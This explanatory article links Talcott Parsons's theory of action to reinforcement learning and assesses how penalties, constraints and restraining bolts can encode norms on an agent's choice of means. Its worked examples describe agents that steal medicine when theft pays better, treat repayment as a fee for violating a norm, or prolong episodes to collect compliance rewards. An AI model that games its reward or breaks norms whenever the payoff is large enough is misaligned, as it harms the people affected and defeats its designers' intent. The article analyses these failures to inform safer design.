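# Where norms on the choice of means could be placed in a reinforcement-learning agent

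## What is normative orientation, and what does a reinforcement-learning agent have in its place?

The sociologist Talcott Parsons used the term "normative orientation" for the factor, beyond a person's circumstances, that guides their choice among the available means to an end. For example, a cashier who needs fifty dollars by Friday could work an extra shift or take the money from the till. Taking the money is quicker, and on a quiet evening it may even be safe. Most cashiers would still work the shift, and an observer who knew only the need and the opportunities would have trouble explaining why.

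Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward. The designer specifies the situations that can arise, the actions available to the agent in each, and what earns a reward, which is expressed as a number. This specification has no separate part for norms. A designer who wants the agent to reach its goal by some means and not others must therefore build that requirement into a part meant for another purpose or add a new part.

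*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) applies Parsons's later theory of whole social systems to populations of AI agents. His early theory of the single act is a closer match for a single agent.

### The unit act

Parsons (1937), in *The Unit Act of Action Systems*, an early passage of *The Structure of Social Action*, looked for the smallest unit that a science of action could work with. He modeled it on the particle of classical mechanics. A particle with mass but no location makes no sense, and similarly, we can't speak of an act unless we can state a certain minimum of facts about it.

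An act needs an actor and an end, which Parsons defines as "a future state of affairs toward which the process of action is oriented". It begins in a situation that would not lead to the end unless the actor did something. Parsons divides the situation solely by control, into conditions, which the actor cannot alter, and means, which the actor can. *Theories of Action and Praxis* (2000), a set of University of Regina lecture notes, gives the example of employees who cannot change their hours or the structure of the business but can decide how to do the work and how to deal with customers.

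The remaining element, normative orientation, is a relation between the others. The actor follows it when choosing among alternative means, "in so far as the situation allows alternatives". If only one route leads to the end, a norm on means has nothing to select, though it might still require the actor to give up. Parsons makes three claims about this selective factor.

People do not choose their means at random. If they did, an observer could record how often they chose each one but would have nothing further to understand.

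Parsons accepts that conditions narrow the choice of means, but not that they fully determine it. Two cashiers with the same need, in front of the same till, can act differently without either misreading the situation.

Parsons also treats normative orientation as independent, with a definite content of its own. On the natural reading, this means that nobody can work it out from the end, the conditions and the list of means, and that one has to know it separately to understand what the actor did. Parsons hedges all of this with "in general" and "in some sense", and he leaves the content open. He requires that some normative orientation be present, "not that this should be of any particular type".

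Parsons then draws several implications, two of which bear on machines. One is that an actor can err, either by failing to attain the end or by failing to make the "right" choice of means. He puts "right" in quotation marks and postpones the question of what the different kinds of error are, but the distinction is already useful. The cashier who empties the till and gets away with it has attained the end, so the error was in the choice of means.

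The other implication is that the theory deals with things as they appear to the actor. Parsons uses "subjective" only in this sense, and uses "objective" to mean from the standpoint of the scientific observer. The actor's own body is therefore part of the situation, and a tired arm is a condition of action much as a locked door is. It also follows, though Parsons does not spell this out here, that two identical movements can be different acts. Two walkers may take the same path round a field, one because there is a fence and the other because the field belongs to someone else. The fence is a condition of the first walker's action, whereas a norm has ruled out a means that was physically available to the second.

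### The utilitarian dilemma

Parsons insisted on an independent factor because of a difficulty he saw in the social theory of his day, which he called the utilitarian dilemma. The label is slightly misleading, because *utilitarianism* usually means the ethical theory of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, and critics have complained that Parsons describes neither of them well. *Overcoming Structure and Agency*, an article that reads Parsons alongside the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that his real target was individualism, above all the rational actor of economics. In that model, each person has their own wants, which the theorist takes as given, and picks the most effective way to satisfy them.

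The difficulty is explaining where the actor's wants come from. If the actor chooses ends independently of everything else in the theory, and no further principle connects one person's ends to another's, the ends vary at random. If the theorist refuses to call them random, they must be explained by heredity and environment. The ends then become further conditions, and the actor's choice disappears from the explanation. Proctor (1977), in *Science and action in the work of Talcott Parsons 1928-50*, takes this second case to its conclusion, where the conditions alone determine action and what the actor thinks about it merely reflects them.

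Parsons tried to avoid this difficulty by treating norms as real causes of action that operate alongside the conditions and cannot be reduced to them. Proctor is not fully persuaded, because saying that both kinds of element belong in the theory and depend on each other does not explain how they combine, and Parsons himself had asked for that explanation.

The dilemma is about ends, while the definition of the unit act places normative orientation in the choice of means. In both places, though, Parsons rules out the same two outcomes, randomness and reduction to the conditions. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom the blog Social Theory Applied (2013) quotes at length, connects the two. He writes that as long as the only norms in the theory concern the effectiveness of means, both readings of the actor stay open and both are deterministic. Neither can explain how an actor could make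 a mistake "in a sense other than the purely cognitive", meaning other than by being misinformed or miscalculating.

Habermas also raises a serious objection to Parsons. He argues that a valid norm obliges people because they recognise it together, for reasons, and expect each other to keep to it. An analysis that begins with an isolated actor can describe a norm's function, which is to regulate the choice of means, but cannot explain what it means for the actor to be bound by the norm. If he is right, the objection applies fully to a model of a single artificial agent, wherever the norm is placed in it. We can still ask the narrower question of whether such a model has room for a factor with the function that Parsons described, whatever makes norms binding on people.

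### Decision processes, policies and return

The usual formal model of a reinforcement-learning agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Sutton and Barto's classic textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent receives a representation of the current state and picks one of the actions available in that state. The environment then produces a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future.

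A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1: a reward one step further away counts for γ times as much. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on expected return, whatever the state:

$$\pi^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k} R_{t+k+1}\right]$$

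Here R is the reward at a given step, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π.

One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. When its battery is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols. Suppose that a successful search brings 2 cans, waiting brings 1, and γ is 0, so that only the next reward counts. If a search on a low battery succeeds nine times in ten, its expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, and the robot should search. If it succeeds only half the time, its expected reward is −0.5, and the robot should wait. Searching is better than waiting when the success rate is above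 80 per cent, and worse when it is below.

### Mapping one scheme onto the other

Set side by side, the two schemes correspond as follows.

| Parsons's unit act | Markov decision process |
|---|---|
| Actor | The agent |
| End | The reward, summed into the return |
| Conditions | The transition probabilities |
| Means | The actions available in each state |
| Normative orientation | No component of that name |

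Parsons's scheme and reinforcement learning are most alike in how they separate what the actor controls from what it does not. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors and sensors therefore usually belong to the environment, and so would a person's muscles and skeleton. Parsons also drew the line by control and placed the body outside the actor, eighty years earlier and for unrelated reasons.

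Ends fit less neatly, because for Parsons an end is a state of affairs, while reward is a stream of numbers. Sutton and Barto connect the two through what they call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of such a stream. This works well enough in simple cases. A robot in a maze loses a point for every step until it gets out, so its end is to be outside. The connection also covers maintaining a state. Parsons allows an end to be a present state that would not last without the actor's effort, and Sutton and Barto's textbook describes an agent that earns a point for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced.

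Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as external to the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it. Parsons counts whatever an actor cannot alter as a condition. Oddly, this makes the end of a reinforcement-learning agent one more condition from the agent's side, which is the result that the second half of the utilitarian dilemma leads to. Engineers have no reason to mind, because they built the agent to serve an end they had chosen. But anything else they write into the reward also reaches the agent as a fact about which outcomes are rewarded.

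What counts as a means depends on the level at which actions are described. In the textbook's example of driving a car, the actions could be muscle twitches, movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, or decisions about where to go. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions. The choice matters a great deal for norms, because "do not cut in ahead of other drivers" does not describe any particular muscle twitch.

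### What the mapping leaves over

The can-collecting robot does have a rule for choosing means, even though the last row of the table is nominally empty. The rule is to maximise expected return, and the "arg max" in the formula applies it to select among the robot's actions.

Maximising is also a substantive rule, because the probabilities and rewards of the office do not determine which rule the robot follows. With a success rate of nine in ten, the maximising robot searches, because it expects 1.5 from searching and 1 from waiting. A robot that always chose the action whose worst outcome was least bad would wait, because a search can end at −3. Both robots have the same end, conditions and means. An observer would need to know which rule each one followed to understand what it did, which is very nearly Parsons's test for a normative orientation.

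Efficiency can therefore count as a norm in Parsons's sense. His definition requires no particular type of orientation, and Proctor describes the utilitarian theories that Parsons criticised as admitting just one normative element, the norm of rationality. *An approach to the analysis of the role of rationality* (Parsons 2018), a short paper he wrote around 1940 for a Harvard seminar, supports this reading. According to the editors' summary, appreciating rational knowledge already depends on "a commitment to norms of rationality". Vanderstraeten, in *Continuity and Change in Parsons' Understanding of Rationality*, reads the paper as mostly restating arguments from the 1937 book, so it is reasonable evidence for the earlier view as well.

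A standard reinforcement-learning agent does have a normative orientation, but its only norm is efficiency. This makes it a close relative of the economic actor whom Parsons thought inadequate, and it has the same trouble with error. Suppose the can-collecting robot can also take cans off people's desks, finished or not, which brings 2 cans at no risk to the battery. Searching is now worse than taking cans from desks at any success rate below 100 per cent, so the optimal robot takes them. Continuing to search the corridors would be a mistake, but nothing in the model makes taking someone's drink one. At exactly 100 per cent the two actions tie, and a policy that chooses between them at random is as optimal as any other. When efficiency is the only norm, the conditions determine the choice unless returns are equal, in which case nothing does.

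In their textbook, Sutton and Barto warn that the reward signal is for telling the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Their example is a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and learns to capture pieces while losing games. They recommend putting knowledge of the "how" into the agent's initial policy or value estimates instead. The knowledge they have in mind is a hint about how to win, which training can overwrite once the agent finds something better. But a norm on means must still hold when the agent finds a more efficient way that is unacceptable.

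Designers could put a second norm, one that can compete with efficiency or limit it, in several places. What would make a device count as a norm is a separate question. The most familiar candidate is a penalty, which the designer subtracts from the reward whenever the agent uses the wrong means. In a constrained MDP, the designer leaves the reward unchanged and sets a ceiling on expected violations or some other expected cost. An action mask gives the unwanted action zero probability in a state before the agent chooses. A shield is a monitor, built from a formal specification, that checks the agent's choices and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a violation. Designers can also start from a reference policy whose conduct they already accept and penalise the trained policy for departing from it. They measure the departure by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability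 distribution is from another. The last candidate is a component that the ordinary model lacks, a separate step of reasoning about which means are permitted.

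## What must a formal device do to count as a norm on means?

A penalty, a mask or a monitor counts as a norm on means if it limits how an artificial agent may pursue its end, as a norm does for the cashier. Five tests make that idea precise enough to apply. They draw on ideas from sociology and philosophy, but the set is original to this reference.

1. The device separates two means to the same end.
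2. It does not give way merely because the end matters more.
3. The agent can violate it, and it then settles what the agent should do next.
4. It applies to act types, such as theft, and not to bare movements.
5. It takes part in the agent's own choice.

### The pharmacy example

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at Georgia Tech, imagined a robot that has to pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy and run, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) explains that, without further guidance, the robot would learn that robbery is the fastest and cheapest way. The robot earns a large reward for getting the medicine and loses a little for every action, and robbery is quicker than waiting for the pharmacist to fill the prescription, according to a passage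 from the researchers' paper reproduced in everwas' *How to train a robot to be nice* (2016).

A simplified version with invented numbers can serve as a test case for every device. The robbery becomes a quiet theft, so the only thing wrong with it is that the agent doesn't pay. The medicine is worth V. Queueing and paying costs 4 in time and money, and it fails one time in five because the shop runs out. The agent bears the whole cost even when it fails, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

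| Action | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value | At V = 10 | At V = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and pay | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8V − 4 | 4 | 76 |
| Take without paying | 1 | 1 | V − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Leave | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Theft beats queueing by

$$(V - 1) - (0.8V - 4) = 0.2V + 3$$

Stealing beats queueing by 3 + 0.2V, where V is the value of the medicine. The thief saves 3 in costs and gains 0.2V by using a method that never fails. The advantage therefore grows with V, from 5 when V is 10 to 23 when V is 100. It grows only because queueing sometimes fails. If queueing always worked, the advantage would be 3 at any V.

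The option to leave also matters, because a norm on means can require the actor to give up the end. When V is between 1 and 5, theft is worth more than going home, but queueing is worth less. At V = 3, for instance, theft is worth 2 and queueing −1.6. In this range, an agent that may not steal should leave without the medicine.

Theft is more efficient than queueing, so the first test needs a comparison in which the two methods are equally efficient. Suppose there is no queue, and paying and stealing both always work and each reduces the return by 1. Both are then worth V − 1, so an agent that only maximises return has no basis for choosing between them. A norm against theft still favours paying. Parsons located normative orientation in this choice among alternative means, and a device that responds only to whether the medicine reached the patient cannot guide it.

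The end in this example is just that the patient has the medicine, so both methods lead to the same end. If we counted honestly acquired medicine and stolen medicine as different ends, every difference in means would become a difference in ends, and there would be nothing left to test.

### When the end matters more

The last two columns of the table differ only in the medicine's value, V. An agent that queues at V = 10 and steals at V = 100 has been weighing a penalty for theft against that value, rather than ruling theft out.

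Robert Nozick drew this distinction for moral rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called rights "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, however good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates the idea with a killer, W, who is about to murder X, Y and Z. A can prevent this only by killing B, who has done nothing. On Nozick's view, A may not kill B, even to prevent three murders. If A's reason for not murdering were instead to minimize the number of murders, A ought to kill B. Nozick called that position a "utilitarianism of rights", according to LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia (Robert Nozick)*, and rejected it because B is a separate person who gets nothing in return for the sacrifice.

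In a milder equivalent from the pharmacy, stealing one box would set off an alarm and scare away three shoplifters. A device that minimises the number of thefts would recommend stealing the box, whereas a side constraint would forbid it. So the second test requires a norm to hold even if the end becomes more valuable, and even if breaking the norm once would prevent other people from breaking it more often.

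Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, find this paradoxical, because if thefts are bad, fewer should be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the paradox depends on assuming both that an act is wrong because its consequences are bad and that we can add up the badness across cases. Nozick accepted neither assumption. His reply won't persuade anyone who does accept them, and a thoroughgoing consequentialist has reason to reject the second test altogether. But the test requires only that side constraints be coherent and that many of the norms people live by have this shape. For example, people keep ordinary promises without working out each time whether keeping them is worthwhile.

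 Ordinary promises are a good example: people keep them without working out afresh each time whether keeping them pays.

In *Practical Reason and Norms*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1999) gives an account of how a norm can do this. He analyses a rule as a reason to perform the required act combined with an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on some of the competing considerations. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife to base decisions about their son's education only on the son's interests. The school fees may interfere badly with Colin's own plans. His promise gives him a reason not to act on that consideration, without reducing its weight.

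When an agent weighs reasons against each other, making one of them ten times heavier can reverse the result. If a norm excludes a reason, that reason's weight no longer matters. In the pharmacy example, a norm against theft that excludes saved time and better odds removes the whole advantage of 0.2V + 3 from consideration, whatever V is.

Philosophers disagree about whether people reason this way. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024) points out that someone faced with conflicting mandatory rules can weigh the values on each side and can also, at least in principle, set the excluded reasons aside. The second test does not depend on settling this disagreement, because it concerns only which choices the agent makes as V rises.

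In *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, Jon Elster (1989) defined social norms as norms that are not oriented towards outcomes. Rational advice has the form "if you want Y, do X". A simple norm has the form "do X", and a more complicated one has the form "if others do Y, do X". The second test is less strict than Elster's definition because it allows a norm to include exceptions that mention outcomes.

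A formal device has to allow exceptions, because some norms plainly yield when the stakes are high. Most people would excuse a parent who stole medicine to save a dying child. Nozick left open whether rights hold in the face of "catastrophic moral horror". One critical chapter, *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), accuses him of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that obligations need not be especially strong reasons. If I have promised to meet a friend for lunch and an elderly relative urgently needs help, the relative's need may defeat the promise.

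The second test concerns which reasons can defeat a norm. The relative's need can defeat the lunch promise, but a better lunch elsewhere presumably can't, however much better it is. On Raz's account, the promise excludes the better lunch but not the emergency. Suppose V is 100 in two pharmacies. In one, the patient will die by morning without the medicine. In the other, a buyer has offered ten times the usual price. A norm with an exception for emergencies permits theft in the first pharmacy and forbids it in the second, but an agent that has only the number V cannot tell the two cases apart.

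A rule such as "never steal unless V exceeds 1,000" is a harder case. It works like a side constraint until V exceeds 1,000, then gives way only because the end matters more. Strictly, it fails the test at the threshold, but it may still be a reasonable rule to build if V never gets near 1,000 in practice.

### After a violation

In Parsons's scheme, an actor can choose the wrong means. A norm that nobody could break would be one of the conditions of action, like a fence. The third test does not require frequent violations. An honest cashier may never steal, but she would be breaking a norm if she did.

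When someone violates an obligation, we usually know what she should do next. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that this is surprisingly hard to formalise. A contrary-to-duty obligation is one that comes into force because someone has violated another obligation. In Chisholm's example, Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them, and in fact he doesn't go.

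Nothing in this story is contradictory. But let O mean "it ought to be that", g that Jones goes and t that he tells them. A natural translation is:

$$O(g), \qquad O(g \to t), \qquad \neg g \to O(\neg t), \qquad \neg g$$

In standard deontic logic, the usual textbook logic of obligation, the first two formulas imply that Jones ought to tell them, O(t), and the last two imply that he ought not to, O(¬t). The logic does not allow both obligations to hold.

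Changing the translation removes the contradiction but makes an informative rule redundant. We could write the rule about going as g → O(t), but then it follows from the fact that Jones stays at home, because a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. Or we could write the rule about staying as O(¬g → ¬t), but then it follows from O(g) alone. The problem arises because standard deontic logic describes only what happens when everything goes as it should, and Jones needs guidance for a situation in which it hasn't.

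The problem also arises in engineering. In Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025), the computer scientists Agata Ciabattoni and Emery Neufeld describe a driving rule that requires 10 metres between a vehicle and those in front of and behind it. If the vehicle behind gets closer than that, a second rule requires slowing down to leave more space in front. They warn that such rules can cause problems for many basic methods of safe reinforcement learning, which enforce conditions that must always hold or eventually come true.

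In the pharmacy case, a suitable contrary-to-duty obligation would require an agent that has stolen the medicine either to return it or to pay and tell the pharmacist. The original norm stays in force, so an agent that has stolen one box is still forbidden to steal another.

However, repayment must not become a fee for violating the norm. Nozick ran into this difficulty when he allowed some violations of people's rights without their consent, provided that the violator compensates them. Lawyers call this protection by a liability rule, as opposed to a property rule, which requires the owner's consent. Yet in the same chapter Nozick wrote that such a system "embodies the use of persons as means", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the liability-rule view fits poorly with the overall tone of his book.

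Suppose the agent can take the medicine and come back later to pay, which lowers its return by a further 3. Taking first and paying later is then worth V − 4, which is more than the 0.8V − 4 from queueing whenever V is positive. An agent that treats repayment as the price of taking will therefore always take first and pay later. To pass the third test, a device has to require repayment and still count the taking as a violation.

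### Acts under descriptions

A norm against theft applies to thefts, and no particular bodily movement makes an act a theft. G. E. M. Anscombe made the general point in *Intention* (1957) with a man who is pumping poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm up and down, working a pump, filling the water tank and poisoning the people in the house, which Anscombe counted as one action under four descriptions. Donald Davidson, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), added a case in which the person acting does not know all the descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room, unaware that he is also alerting a prowler.

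John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) helps explain where a description like "theft" comes from. Searle distinguished rules that regulate something people could do anyway, as table manners regulate eating, from constitutive rules, which make a new kind of act possible and have the form "X counts as Y in context C". Moving a piece of wood counts as checkmate only because chess has rules. Handing over a banknote counts as paying, and a box on a shelf counts as the pharmacist's property, only within institutions that have such rules.

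Suppose the agent lifts a box off the shelf and carries it out of the door. This is theft if the pharmacy owns the box and nobody has paid, but collection if the patient paid online that morning, and it may be a delivery if the agent works for the pharmacy. The agent could also steal the box by getting a child to carry it out, or by altering the pharmacy's records so that the prescription appears as paid. A device that blocks the movement "carry a box past the till" would therefore stop the legitimate collection but would not stop the agent from altering the records.

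Parsons had his own reason for avoiding bare movements. He wrote that a bridge does consist of atoms of iron and carbon, but that these are not useful units for a student of action. He thought analysis should stop at whatever forms a complete means or condition for the actor, because anything finer belongs to another science. This gives some guidance on how finely to describe actions, which Sutton and Barto's driving example left open. A norm should describe actions at a level where the actor's means are recognisable as means.

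The state of a Markov decision process can include who owns the box and whether anyone has paid for it, so the same movement can count as theft in some states and collection in others. This seems to solve the problem, and in the worked example it does, because the designer already classified one of the three actions by labelling it "take without paying". The fourth test is therefore most demanding in situations that nobody labelled in advance, where something in the device, or someone behind it, has to work out whether altering a record amounts to theft.

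### The agent's own choice

If the pharmacist locks the medicine in a cabinet, the agent can no longer steal it, so it queues and pays. This is the result the norm calls for, but the agent's way of choosing has not changed. Parsons's selective factor operates among the means an actor controls, and the lock has only removed one of them.

The difference becomes visible if the pharmacist forgets to lock the cabinet, but it can also show up earlier. Suppose an agent sets out to steal the medicine, loses 1 on the attempt, finds the cabinet locked and only then joins the queue. At V = 10 it can expect 3, whereas an agent that planned to queue from the start can expect 4. At V = 3 the second agent would not have made the trip. When a norm is part of how an agent chooses, it affects the whole plan, including steps long before any opportunity to break it.

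This demand is much weaker than Habermas's requirement that people recognise a norm together and for reasons. The norm only has to help determine which of the available actions the agent selects, so the agent doesn't need to be conscious or have any understanding of property.

The fifth test is compatible with the third, because an agent can violate a norm even if that norm always prevails in its choice. The agent may wrongly believe that the patient has already paid, or it may face two norms that it cannot satisfy together. In either case, it needs to know what to do after the violation.

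### Does action divide into ends and means?

In *The Creativity of Action* (1992), the sociologist Hans Joas rejects an assumption behind all five tests, that people generally fix an end first and then look for means to it. He argues that people's ends are often vague until they begin to act, and that the means at hand can suggest new ends. Someone who goes to a pharmacy for cough medicine may talk to the pharmacist and decide to see a doctor instead. If most action is like this, norms shape ends and means together, and "norm on means" describes only part of what norms do.

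This is a serious criticism of Parsons's description of people. It is weaker when applied to a standard reinforcement-learning agent, because a designer fixes the reward before training and so builds the division between means and ends into the model. Even for such an agent, what counts as an end depends on the level of description. Reaching the counter is the end of walking across the shop and a means of getting the medicine. An agent that sets itself intermediate goals could treat a forbidden means as one of its ends. The tests take the end to be whatever the reward specifies, so an intermediate goal such as "get the box out of the shop" still counts as a means and remains subject to the norm.

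## Can a norm be a penalty in the reward?

A reward penalty makes a forbidden means expensive. On every step on which the agent breaks the norm, the designer subtracts a fixed amount p from the original reward R:

$$R'(s,a) = R(s,a) - p\,N(s,a)$$

N(s,a) is 1 if taking action a in state s violates the norm, and 0 otherwise. Training works as before, with R′ in place of R, so the designer needs no new algorithm or component. Choosing p is the difficult part.

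### The size of the penalty

In the pharmacy example, a penalty deters theft only if it exceeds the whole advantage of theft over queueing:

$$p > 0.2V + 3$$

The penalty has to exceed 5 when the medicine is worth 10, and 23 when it is worth 100. Suppose a designer tests the agent at V = 10 and, to be safe, sets the penalty at 10, twice the minimum. The agent queues in every test. It keeps queueing until V rises above 35, and then it steals. At V = 100, theft yields 89 after the penalty, while queueing yields 76. The agent is still working correctly, maximising R′ as it did at V = 10.

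A much larger penalty deters theft at higher values of V, but it distorts other choices if the agent can break the norm by accident. At p = 1,000, the agent doesn't steal until V is close to 5,000. Suppose, though, that on one trip in a hundred the card reader fails, nobody notices, and the agent walks out with medicine it hasn't paid for. Queueing then carries an expected penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. At V = 10, this lowers the value of queueing from 4 to −6, so the agent leaves without the medicine. The table below gives the agent's choice at several penalties, with this risk included.

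| Penalty | At V = 10 | At V = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steals | Steals |
| 10 | Queues | Steals |
| 50 | Queues | Queues |
| 1,000 | Leaves | Queues |

A penalty of 50 gives the right result in both columns. Any penalty between about 5 and 400 would work at V = 10, and any between about 23 and 7,600 would work at V = 100. A designer who knows roughly what the medicine can be worth and how often payments fail can therefore choose a suitable penalty.

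Both limits depend on the costs, the probabilities and the value of the end, not on how wrong theft is. The decision to penalise theft at all has the independent content that Parsons required of a normative orientation, but the size of the penalty mostly lacks it.

A person who refuses to steal still goes to shops, even though a card reader might fail without her noticing. She may think that such an accident isn't theft, or expect to go back and pay if she finds out. To give an agent similar norms, a designer needs a way to describe sequences of events, such as taking something, failing to pay and later coming back to do so.

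### Normative restraining bolts

To handle such sequences, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted the restraining bolt, a technique that Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019 for safe reinforcement learning. The technique is named after a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey. In the pharmacy, a normative restraining bolt works as follows.

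1. The designer labels the relevant facts at each step, such as *take*, *pay* and *leave*.

2. The designer writes the condition for violating the norm in linear temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". Theft could be

$$\Diamond\,\big(\textit{take} \wedge (\neg\textit{pay}\;\,U\;\textit{leave})\big)$$

which means that at some point the agent takes a box and then doesn't pay for it before leaving.

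3. A standard procedure turns the formula into a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. Here it needs three: nothing owed, box unpaid, and violation. Taking a box moves the automaton to "box unpaid", and paying moves it back. Leaving with the box unpaid moves it to "violation".

4. The agent's state now includes the automaton's state. The agent can therefore take account of an unpaid box even if nothing else in the environment records it.

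5. Each time an automaton reaches its violation state, the agent loses the penalty for that norm. With several norms, each has its own automaton and its own penalty.

6. The automaton then resets, so that a second theft costs as much as the first.

Without the reset, the automaton would stay in its violation state permanently. The agent would then either receive no further penalty for stealing again or keep losing points long after it had stopped. If a norm requires something to remain true until a deadline, the automaton returns to its previous state instead of its initial one, because the norm is still in force.

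The original restraining bolt rewarded an agent for satisfying a formula. Rewarding compliance differs from punishing violations, and it causes problems when norms are conditional. An agent complies with "do not cut wood at a tree" on every step it spends away from trees. If each of those steps earns a reward, the agent gains by prolonging the episode (a single run of the task). Neufeld and colleagues found that their agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

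They worked out a small case in which a travelling merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each resource unloaded at a market. A norm forbids taking wood from a tree but allows taking ore from a rock. The merchant earns a reward r for each step on which it complies, and the discount factor is 0.9. To make obeying the norm worth more than taking the wood, r must exceed 103.1. But the merchant can also stay in an area full of bandits and keep trying and failing to escape. This ends in a loss of 50 points, but it makes the episode longer and so earns more rewards for compliance. To make trading worth more than staying with the bandits, r must be below 60.0. No value of r meets both requirements.

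A penalty for violations avoids this problem because the merchant earns nothing for standing still. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as a condition whose breach leads to a sanction.

### Penalties after a violation

Separate penalties also let a designer express contrary-to-duty obligations. In one of Neufeld and colleagues' experiments, the merchant was obliged to avoid dangerous areas and, if bandits attacked it in one, to give up its goods without fighting. The penalty was 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for refusing to give up the goods. The map forced the merchant to cross one dangerous area, where it gave up its goods. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although the route through that area offered more resources. Without the reset, the merchant would have entered the second area as well,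 because avoiding it would no longer have reduced its penalty.

In the pharmacy, the designer could set a penalty p for theft and a further penalty q for not paying afterwards. Paying later costs 3, so an agent that has already stolen the medicine will pay if q is greater than 3. To stop the agent from stealing and paying later to avoid the queue, p must also exceed the advantage of doing so, 0.2V, which is 2 at V = 10 and 20 at V = 100. The repayment then counts as a duty that follows the theft, and the theft still counts as a violation. Both results depend on the designer choosing large enough penalties.

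### Minimising violations and respecting a constraint

In 2025 the same three researchers published a version of the method that treats each norm as a separate objective, in the paper that Ciabattoni and Neufeld summarised for Robohub. They call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, no other policy does better on any of the norms. Such a policy exists only if the norms never conflict in a way that makes obeying one require violating another. Their theorem is that a maximally compliant policy minimises, for each norm i, the discounted count of violations:

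$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t} N_i(t)\right]$$

N_i(t) is 1 if the agent violates norm i at step t, and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not include V, the value of the medicine, so a maximally compliant agent in the original pharmacy example wouldn't steal however large V was. This is a considerable improvement on a penalty of 10, but it is still weaker than Nozick's side constraints, which forbid a violation even when it would prevent other violations.

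The count normally covers only the agent's own violations, so in the earlier example, where stealing one box would scare away three shoplifters, the agent would leave the box alone. But the formula adds up the agent's violations over time. Suppose a fault in its payment software will make the agent walk out with two unpaid boxes later, and the only way to prevent this is to steal a repair tool now. A side constraint against theft forbids taking the tool, but an agent that aims to minimise an undiscounted count should take it, because one theft is fewer than two.

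Discounting makes the answer depend on timing. With γ at 0.9, a theft six steps away has a weight of 0.53, so two of them count for 1.06. That is more than the weight of 1 for stealing the tool now, so the agent steals it. A theft ten steps away has a weight of 0.35, so two count for 0.70 and the agent leaves the tool alone. In the second case the agent does what a side constraint requires, but only because the other thefts are further off. Designers usually choose γ to help the agent learn its main task, but here it also determines how many later thefts count as much as one theft now.

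### Computing the penalties

The theorem describes the policy a designer should want if the aim is to minimise violations, but it doesn't identify the penalties that will produce that policy. In 2024 the researchers found their penalties by trial and error. The 2025 paper gives an algorithm that computes them from a ranking of the norms, with the agent's ordinary reward ranked last.

In the pharmacy at V = 10, each option has two scores, one for violations and one for reward. Queueing has 0 violations and a reward of 4, theft has 1 and 9, and leaving has 0 and 0. The algorithm first keeps the options with the fewest violations, queueing and leaving, and then picks the one with the higher reward, queueing. It then finds the smallest penalty that makes queueing better than every alternative by a small margin. This penalty is just above 5, and at V = 100 it would be just above 23. If the model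 includes both values, the algorithm can choose a penalty that works for both. If the medicine is worth more than any value in the model, the minimum penalty will be too small. A constrained MDP can also yield a penalty, as a Lagrange multiplier, but there the designer starts from a ceiling on violations instead of a ranking.

Real problems have far more policies to compare. The researchers tested the algorithm in three versions of the merchant's world, training the merchant for 5,000 or 10,000 episodes.

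In the first, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset. This norm took priority over avoiding dangerous areas, and the only route to the market crossed one. An agent with only the norm against danger walked in circles near its home until time ran out, so penalties can also cause stalling when doing nothing is the safest way to comply. With both norms, the merchant crossed one dangerous area to reach the market and avoided another that would have brought in more resources. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The more important norm had the smaller penalty, so the size of a penalty doesn't reliably show how important the norm is. Computing the two penalties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

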